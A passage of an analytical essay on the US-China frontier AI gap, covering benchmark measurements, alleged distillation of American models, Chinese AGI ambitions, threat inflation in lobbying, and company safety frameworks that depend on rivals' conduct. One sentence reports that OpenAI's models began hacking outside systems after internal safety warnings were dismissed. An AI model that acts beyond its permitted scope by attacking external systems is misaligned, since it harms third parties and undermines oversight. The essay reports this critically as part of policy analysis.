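A developer can raise a model's test scores without improving it as much on other tasks. It can train the model on questions that resemble a public test, or on the test itself. It can also use distillation, training the model on a stronger model's answers, which may let it match those answers on common tasks but leave it weaker on unfamiliar ones. Some of this shows up on unpublished tests, which is one reason CAISI measures larger gaps than the developers do. American developers can train to public tests too, so the practice distorts the gap only if one side does it more.

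Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting its models' answers through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, lists the alleged exchanges by company: at least 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. These counts are Anthropic's own and cover different periods. They don't correspond to the models' scores, since Moonshot had the strongest model of the four on Epoch's index but far fewer alleged exchanges than Alibaba or MiniMax. SCSP acknowledges that test scores alone cannot show how much of the Chinese models' gains came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

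The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking results might be a sign of copying, but Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* gives a counterexample from a private test built from real security flaws, including one at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on that test, so its ability was evidently real even if it was distilled from Opus 4.6, as alleged.

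Where a model's abilities came from hardly matters to someone worried about attacks. It matters more for predicting the race, because a developer that depends on copying will struggle to overtake the models it copies, and may slow down if American companies block its access. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month gap, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

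### The House committees' report

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on Chinese AI models in the American economy. During their investigation, which began in April, they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, security executives and federal agencies.

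The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. They also wrote that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The first conclusion makes China look weaker than its models' scores, but it is compatible with the second because a copied ability to hack is still dangerous.

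The chairmen's foreword supports the second conclusion by citing Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was comparable to a model from five months earlier, and CAISI's judgement that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The committees are right if they mean that six months is no longer a safe minimum. But the lag they cite is only a month shorter than the old assumption, and Barry's estimate for the same model is six to seven months. A reader could easily come away thinking that the American lead in hacking had vanished. The report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence.

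### Estimates made at the time

Public estimates of the gap have often been shorter than the measurements. In July 2026, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, as saying it was two to three months.

| When | Estimate of the gap | Measurement |
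|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Three months (an unnamed American AI executive) | About 2.5 months when R1 came out, about 6 by mid-April |
| April 2026 | Two months (implied by DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Weeks (Chow) | 4 to 5 months |
| October 2026 | Two to three months (Zhang) | 4 to 5 months for the best models of that summer |
| November 2026 | Less than a safe six months in hacking (House committees) | 4 to 7 months |

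The first row supports the executive's estimate more strongly than the evidence available in 2025 did. On Epoch's current scores, R1 was only 3 points behind OpenAI's o1 when DeepSeek released it in January, so the estimate was roughly right then. It was out of date by the time the House committee published it in April, because OpenAI had released o3 and the gap had grown to over 7 points.

Chow's "weeks" probably reflects K3's ranking just behind two American models that were one and five weeks old. Those ages reflect when the two models came out, but K3 had reached only the level that leading models had reached in March. In the same article, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

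Several of the shortest estimates come from sources with reasons to make Chinese AI look good. DeepSeek was promoting its own model, and Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published Chow's article. An American official who repeated such figures would make the same mistake as the analysts who believed Khrushchev's boasts about missiles. People have also overstated the American lead. Zhang said that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough, but the longest gap Epoch has measured since 2023 is 14 months.

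These errors are much smaller than those in the missile forecasts, but they could still affect a decision about testing. A developer can spend three more months testing a model and keep its lead if the rival is eight months behind, and probably if the rival is four and a half months behind. If its executives believe the gap is a few weeks, they may think they don't have time for the tests.

### What neither side can see

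Outside testers can usually examine only the models that developers let them use, and they may underrate those a little. UK AISI says it did not tune its setup to get the best from open-weight models, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Internal models, secret state projects and unreported stocks of chips are the larger uncertainty, because any of them could make China more advanced than its public models suggest.

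Chinese companies have so far published their best known models quickly. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights within 11 days of announcing it, and a company that competes by giving away good models has little reason to withhold them. The companies' behavior isn't evidence of how a state project would behave. The House committees also note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would leave outsiders with less to test.

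American companies also withhold some models from the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In CAISI's tests, it scored 57% at building attacks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in that comparison. The American lead in hacking that spring was therefore larger than the gap between the two countries' public models.

Chinese analysts also have to guess how quickly American companies are improving. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,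 saying it could help other developers speed up. Chinese readers therefore lack most of the evidence they would need to check this alarming conclusion.

Suppose analysts on each side assume that a rival's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, which adds 7 points at a rate of 14 points a year. An American analyst who makes this allowance only for Moonshot raises Kimi K3 from 157 to 164 and concludes that China has passed Claude Fable 5, at 162. A Chinese analyst who makes it only for Anthropic raises Fable 5 to 169 and concludes that China is 12 points behind instead of 5. If the Chinese analyst also assumes that METR's doubling applies to Epoch's index, the six months add 14 points and the gap becomes 19. Making the same allowance for both companies leaves the gap at 5 points.

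## What Chinese developers and officials are aiming for

Test scores measure how good Chinese models are, but not what their developers want. Several American companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. If Chinese leaders want the same things and expect them soon, they have a strong reason to close a gap of a few months. If they mainly want useful software in factories and hospitals, they can tolerate the gap.

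### What the government has asked for

In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed for the country to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council wrote of gaining a "first-mover advantage" and listed national defence among the uses of AI. Beijing has therefore been competing for leadership for almost a decade, but a country could meet all these targets without building a superintelligence.

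In August 2025 China's State Council issued a policy known as AI Plus, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which is mostly about adoption. The council wants uptake of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The listed uses range from crop breeding to elder care. The council also wants better chips, very large computing clusters and new model designs. These would help anyone trying to build AGI, but AGI is not one of the policy's stated goals.

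The five-year plan that China's legislature passed in March 2026 mentions AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan, including a call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". A LessWrong post was headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, although the call takes up less than half a sentence of the 140-page document. A commenter pointed out that even a short phrase may matter, because the goals in these plans usually affect who gets promoted.

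The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", which would describe any chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The State Council used the term in a list of research topics in 2017. Depending on the translation, a reader may conclude that China has pursued either AGI or versatile software for nine years.

### Companies with larger ambitions

Some Chinese executives state their goals much more clearly. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the technology analyst Kyle Chan names Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions in an industry that talks about AGI less than the American industry does. Wu also has a commercial reason to forecast superintelligence, since Alibaba rents out computing power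 and the forecast helps justify building more.

The aims of Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, are harder to establish. In January 2026 he spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Tsinghua University organised with Zhipu, the developer known abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu's founder and the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models also spoke there, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The event's name is weak evidence of his aims, because "AGI" is also a marketing term in China. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that is jokingly billed as "all about bubbles". Moonshot's products are better evidence, since a company content with cheap, adequate models would hardly have needed one as large as Kimi K3. However, Moonshot may have built it to win customers and not as a step towards AGI.

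Other Chinese researchers are trying to reach human-level AI by building systems that learn by acting in the physical world through robots, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that in 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". The project drew little attention abroad. Its first task was to bring AI into Wuhan's industries, so it fits both the view that China wants AGI and the view that it wants industry to adopt AI.

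An observer who watches only for giant language models could miss a serious attempt at AGI of this kind, just as Western analysts missed Iraq's calutrons.

### Money and chips

American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025. Cai Cuihong, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University, cites this Stanford figure in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai warns that the figure overstates the difference because it leaves out Chinese state funds and public infrastructure. The Bank of China, for instance, has announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of investment. But American spending on data centres could reach $1 trillion in 2027 alone, according to estimates that Chan quotes in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026).

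Low spending by Chinese companies is not good evidence of modest aims, because they can't buy whatever they want. Chan says American export controls limit their computing power and make it harder for them to train large models. A company that wants superintelligence but lacks the chips is therefore hard to distinguish from one that doesn't want it.

How these companies use additional chips would be better evidence of their aims. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If Chinese buyers use such chips mostly to serve customers, their priority is probably adoption, but if they pool them for one enormous training run, they are behaving more like the American companies.

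### Application first, or AGI by another name

Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously as a technology to spread through the economy but do not organise policy around AGI. He told Congress much the same in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) also contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further, arguing that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

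In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic had the stronger case on government policy, since China had no central AGI project and its leading labs had far less money than their American rivals. The believer's best argument was that DeepSeek's success had attracted new state attention and investment.

The fullest case for the opposite view is Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. It cites a state-backed institute for general AI that opened in Beijing in 2020, city policies in Beijing and Shanghai, and an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". It argues that adoption and frontier research support each other, so evidence that Beijing wants adoption does not show that it is indifferent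 to frontier research. This is a good point, and Cai agrees that valuing application does not mean giving up frontier work.

The weakness of the Jamestown case is that it relies on texts that may not be about AGI. It translates the ambiguous Chinese term as AGI throughout, and counts a contest for more than 120 companies in Inner Mongolia as part of the pursuit of AGI. It also treats the AI Plus targets for devices and agents as targets for "applied AGI", and says a 2018 speech by Xi presupposed AGI ambitions, though he did not use the term.

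Considering the government and the companies separately resolves much of the disagreement. The published evidence suggests that the government puts adoption first and keeps AGI open as a possibility, while a few leading companies want to build AGI or something beyond it. These aims do not necessarily conflict. The government can benefit from DeepSeek's ambitions without sharing them, and it could adopt them quickly if they began to look realistic.

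Still, R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared on the Brookings podcast with Chan, cautions against treating the race as a purely American idea. He thinks Americans use the idea more to justify decisions after the fact, while in China it is more deeply built into politics and economics.

### A program nobody would announce

Almost all of this evidence comes from documents and speeches that Chinese officials and executives chose to publish, and most foreigners read them in translation. They show what leaders want officials, investors and foreigners to hear, and how their emphasis changes over time. They cannot show which of the many published goals are enforced, or reveal secret orders and military projects. Any hidden superintelligence program, for example, would not appear in the five-year plan.

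Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said of Chinese AI in May 2025, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added, "We should assume that at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). A mild version of this assumption is reasonable, because most developers have internal models better than the ones they sell. But Kuiken did not say how much better, and an assumption that analysts must always make is hard to refute, as was the story that the Soviets had hidden missiles in barns.

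Searching for physical traces is a better method. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that an American AGI project should monitor chip smuggling, the most important Chinese organisations and researchers, and the electricity use of Chinese data centres. One of its reasons is that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% estimate that a secret program exists. Official silence should not change this, because officials would be silent either way. Suppose also that a thorough search would find signs of a real program 60% of the time, and misleading signs 10% of the time if there were no program. These numbers are invented. The estimate then becomes:

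- if the search finds nothing: (10% × 40%) ÷ (10% × 40% + 90% × 90%), or about 5%
- if the search finds signs: (10% × 60%) ÷ (10% × 60% + 90% × 10%), or 40%

A search that finds nothing is reassuring but doesn't prove that there is no program. Even if a search finds something alarming, it is still more likely than not that there is no program.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. This is consistent with a hidden program, but also with ordinary worry about espionage or arrest. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology control typical of the nuclear arms race.

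### Mistaking a rival for oneself

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do, can make China look more or less dangerous than it is. An American executive who believes that the first company to build AGI will dominate the world may assume that Beijing believes this too. He then sees every Chinese data centre as part of a race to AGI, and may cut his company's testing to win that race, even though the Chinese government is mostly trying to automate its factories.

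An observer who worries about losing control of AI can make the more hopeful mistake of expecting China to slow down. Chinese officials often talk about control, and he assumes they will act on that concern as he would. The State Council asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in both 2017 and 2025. The new five-year plan includes risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and in March 2026 the industry minister said AI must "remain under the control of people".

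However, the officials may not be worried about the same thing. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security from enemies, as the translators of AI Plus point out. When Xi called for "autonomous and controllable" systems in April 2025, he was talking about chips and software, and in Chinese policy that phrase usually means independence from foreign suppliers. The only specific risks listed in the five-year plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, mention a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, who don't make policy yet, though some of them will. The students ranked misaligned AI last among existential risks, far behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

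People who fear losing control of AI may still respond by building more of it. At the legislative meetings in March 2026, Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control. He and two other delegates who warned about cyberattacks all recommended using AI to defend against them. Qi's company sells cyber defence, so he had a commercial reason to say this. But many Americans who fear losing control of AI, including Amodei, also keep building it, so Americans have little reason to expect fear alone to stop anyone in China.

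Actions that cost something are better evidence than statements for testing either assumption:

| Assumption | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese leaders share Silicon Valley's goals | Officials win promotion for spreading AI, and companies use most new chips to serve customers | The state gives scarce chips to one developer, leading researchers stop publishing, or companies keep their best models for AI research |
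| Chinese leaders who fear losing control will slow down | Developers release models on schedule after worrying test results | Regulators block a powerful model, or a developer gives up a lead to finish its tests |

Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3 is an example of the last kind, though it lasted only two weeks. Still, at least some people in China take misaligned AI seriously. Cai, for example, proposes that the two countries develop common tests for dangerous models, including tests of whether AI agents depart from human objectives, and set up a way to notify each other of serious accidents.

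### How Chinese analysts see American AI

Chinese observers also have an American program to interpret. On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine federal scientific data, national laboratory computers and automated experiments to speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology. His administration compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An advisory commission had already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024. A Chinese analyst inclined to assume the worst could cite both the comparison and the recommendation.

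The published Chinese commentary is calmer than that. Li (2025) wrote *America's Genesis Mission* at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank. Li thinks the order is clearly aimed at China even though it names no country, but calls the Manhattan Project label little more than a political rallying point. The wartime project solved one set of engineering problems in secret, whereas AI advances through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing power that no country can monopolise. Li also expects trouble from cuts to federal research, power shortages and agencies that do not want to share. Zhang, in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, objects that Washington only buys AI services, which it neither controls nor understands.

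Neither Li nor Cai uses the American program to argue for a Chinese crash program. Li describes the competition as a "protracted war" rather than a sprint. Cai thinks American pressure might push China towards a breakthrough but might also lead to wasteful duplication.

Newspapers have put more emphasis on a race. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, presents a Chinese research system as a challenge to Genesis. The system went into service on 23 December, 29 days after Trump's Genesis order. Its builders can hardly have designed it and connected it to the national supercomputing network in that time, so most of the work probably began before there was an order to respond to.

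Chinese officials have used foreign competition to argue for speed, most clearly in the State Council's 2017 plan. The council wrote that the major developed countries were making AI a central part of their strategies and that China therefore had to seize the initiative. This fairly described what those countries were publishing and did not rely on guesses about hidden programs. In the same document, the council also asked for more attention to safety risks.

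Fear of falling behind may matter less now. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier China's science policymakers still felt they were catching up with the United States. The new five-year plan has a more confident tone, yet it promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies. If fear were the main motive, the urgency would probably have faded as confidence grew.

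Chinese analysts also notice worst-case thinking in Washington. Cai says the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies focus on unlikely but very damaging possibilities, and so tend to favour restricting technology in advance. Cai says this leads to tighter limits on what China can buy, but does not say it leads to less testing of American models. Cai also cites a dispute over a Utah data centre, in which people linked the centre's local opponents to China and later conceded that there was no evidence.

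The calm view of the Genesis Mission could itself be a mistake if analysts reached it by looking for an American state program. The main American effort to build AGI is a contest among private companies, which are spending far more than the government. An analyst used to national plans might correctly judge that the Genesis Mission falls short of a Manhattan Project, yet underestimate how fast the companies are moving.

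## Policy arguments and company safety rules that cite a rival

American executives, lobbyists and officials have cited Chinese AI since 2017 to argue for public money, military contracts, lighter regulation and tighter export controls. These arguments hurry deployment only if they change how carefully somebody tests or releases a system. A lobbyist who cites China to defeat a law requiring safety tests may have this effect, but a company that cites China to get cheaper electricity does not. AI companies have also stated in their own safety rules what they will do if competitors are careless.

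### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) put a race to AGI at the top of its annual recommendations to Congress. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The program would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts and give their supplies the Defense Department's top priority rating, and neither measure concerns safety.

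The supporting evidence is in a chapter of the full report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), and most of it shows the United States ahead:

- **Chips.** Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. The commission thought them unlikely to catch up at scale on their own with current technology.
- **Compute.** Three American companies had 67% of the world's cloud computing market, and China's three largest had about 8%.
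- **Models.** Industry insiders told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind. In April Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said at least two years.
- **People.** In 2022, 57% of elite AI researchers worked in the United States and 12% in China.

The trend was less favorable to the United States. China's share of those researchers had been under 3% in 2019, and by June 2024 some analysts thought two Chinese models had caught up with GPT-4 on some measures. The commission also described the Chinese military's AI purchases, most of which were for autonomous vehicles, surveillance and maintenance.

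None of this amounts to a Chinese program to build AGI. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely counted only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Lovely also found mistakes, such as repeated references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These are embarrassing, but they don't undermine the comparison of chips and compute.

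The commissioners may have had better evidence than they published, because they received classified briefings and can send Congress a classified annex. But when Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea, explained it to Axios (2025), he said he had urged his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. He would hardly have needed this argument if he had secret proof of a Chinese AGI program. His reasoning is close to worst-case assessment, because he wanted the country to race without waiting for evidence that a rival was racing too.

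Kuiken was right to expect a surprise. DeepSeek released R1 two months after the report, and on Epoch's scores it was only about two and a half months behind OpenAI's best model, a much smaller gap than the commission's estimates suggested. But Kuiken gave Axios this account after R1 came out, so hindsight may have made him remember the warning as clearer than it was. A strong model from a private company is also weak evidence that the Chinese state is trying to build AGI.

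When Axios asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken said the country would have to confront risks along the way, but that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. Someone who ranks the dangers this way will favour racing even if a Chinese program is unlikely, so better intelligence about China might not have changed his recommendation.

The commission's own staff has since weakened the case for it. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission, Luong (2026) takes the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI to mean broadly capable systems and finds that Chinese officials expect to lead through widespread adoption. Luong leaves open whether they prefer this strategy or have settled for it because they lack chips.

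The proposed program would also have cost far less than companies were already spending on AI. The Washington Times reported in May 2025 that Kuiken put its cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

The United States started the original Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, but continued after it had become clear that Germany had no serious rival project, as the writer Gwern points out in a comment that Obsolete reprints. A government that starts racing because of an estimate of a rival's program may not stop when that estimate changes.

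### Lobbying that cites China

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, as Transformer recounts. He was testifying after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His figure can hardly have included private investment, in which the United States was far ahead. Scale AI was selling to the Defense Department, which gave it a $249 million deal in 2022.

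The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, found people making the same appeal to China in debates over antitrust law, data privacy and industrial policy. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. A company that uses one argument for all its proposals probably wants them for other reasons. But more data centres and looser copyright rules would not remove a safety test, even if they led to stronger models sooner.

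In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of powerful models to test them for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

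Opponents of regulation then used the race with China to argue against state AI laws as a whole. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. That May, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The administration's Action Plan, published in July, also discouraged state regulation, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By then, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China overtake the United States.

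The lobbyists' prediction has had one modest test. California passed a milder law in 2025, which makes large developers publish their safety policies, and American models were still four to five months ahead the following summer. A stricter law might have delayed releases longer without ending the lead. If a law delayed every release by a month, a five-month lead would shrink to four months and stay there, because developers would continue training the next model while they tested the last one. The lead would keep shrinking only if the law also slowed research, for example by limiting how developers use their internal models.

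The Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said the opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, so its account of the lobbying is not neutral either. Many of its quotations come from published essays, testimony, advertisements and policy documents, which readers can check.

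### Arguing for a longer lead

Some companies cite China when they ask for more government restrictions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chips, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead.

Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are level or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It proposes to relieve that pressure by lengthening the American lead, as its CEO, Dario Amodei, had proposed after DeepSeek released R1.

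A longer lead over China would improve safety only if American companies spent the extra time on it. Those companies also compete with one another, and a lead over China would not slow that race. Anthropic itself wants democracies to adopt AI faster. Tighter controls may also create a security dilemma, in which Chinese leaders take them as proof that the United States means to keep China down, and so put more effort into catching up.

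Anthropic would gain from export controls that hold back its competitors. Nvidia, which would gain from selling more chips to China, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company says its policy will keep the United States ahead, but since both would gain, their interests do not help decide which is right.

### A test for threat inflation

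Four questions help to separate a fair warning from an inflated one:

1. What did the speaker claim?
2. What evidence was available at the time?
3. What did the speaker stand to gain?
4. What proved true?

The answer to the second question determines whether a claim was inflated, because a speaker with no evidence may be right by luck and a careful estimate may be wrong. The answer to the third only shows how closely to check the evidence.

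Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. The best-known public evidence from that year, the State Council's AI plan, did not announce a crash program to build AGI. Nine years on, no such project has come to light, and Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, as a large state project would require. Nobody can rule out a secret project, but Altman presented it as fact, and on the public evidence he inflated the threat.

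The second claim is from Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners behind the 2024 recommendation. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint. The commission's published report gave no evidence for this, though DeepSeek's founder had already said he wanted to build AGI. Helberg's statement has proved roughly right about a few companies, but the evidence still suggests that the government puts AI adoption first. Most listeners would take "China" to mean the state, so he too claimed more than the public evidence supported.

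Anthropic's factual claims in *2028* have held up better. It wrote in May 2026 that a shortage of compute was holding Chinese developers back, and that American models were at least several months ahead. It cited an analysis predicting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cited complaints from Chinese executives, who wanted to buy American chips and so had a reason to complain. Later tests put that summer's best Chinese models four to five months behind, and in November a news report gave export controls as one reason the gap might widen.

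Nobody can yet check Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead. Its account of China overtaking the United States is a scenario, but a politician who quoted it alone could easily make it sound like a forecast.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. David Sacks welcomed the accord as companies accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei, who had been arguing for slower development, called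 it only a start.

That week Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A president might refuse because he expects the other side to cheat or because he is confident of winning without its help, so the refusal does not show that Trump was assuming the worst about China.

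The accord is some evidence that fear of China doesn't prevent all American restraint, since an administration that thought any caution would give China the lead would have had little reason to ask for audits. But the promises are voluntary and China has made no matching ones, so a company that later wanted to drop them could cite Chinese competition.

Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures at American companies. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report is much better evidence of haste than anything in the lobbying, but Basu does not connect the events it describes with China.

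### Safety rules that depend on other developers

The leading AI companies publish policies setting out which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and which safeguards they will apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version |
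| Rival behaviour that permits weaker safeguards | Releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Not following Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry | Not adopting similar protocols |
| Proof required | Rigorous confirmation that the risks have changed | None; Anthropic needs confidence that others comply before its stronger commitments apply | None specified |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Anthropic | Google |
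| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement | Public risk reports, with some redactions and outside review | None specified for this clause |
| What remains in any case | Safeguards stronger than the rival's | The safeguards in Anthropic's own plan | Not specified |

Google DeepMind's condition is the loosest. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. It has since revised the framework, so this wording may no longer apply.

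### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI set out its exception when it published version 2 of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it promises to do four things:

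1. confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly
3. judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose that 100 people want to carry out a cyberattack and a rival's free model already enables 60 of them. Weaker safeguards on an equally capable OpenAI model might enable only a few more. The argument works only if the two models are equally capable. A company's newest model can often do things that no rival's model can, and weak safeguards on it can then add to the danger even if rivals' safeguards are also weak. Because Chinese models have usually been months behind, American companies should rarely be able to meet the third condition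 by pointing to China.

If executives overestimated a Chinese model and believed it was as capable as their own, they might wrongly conclude that loosening their safeguards would add little risk.

The fourth condition is weaker than it looks. If every developer had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. The company also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

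Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The timing makes it plausible that competitive pressure influenced the clause, but it does not show that OpenAI had Chinese developers in mind.

### Anthropic's change of default

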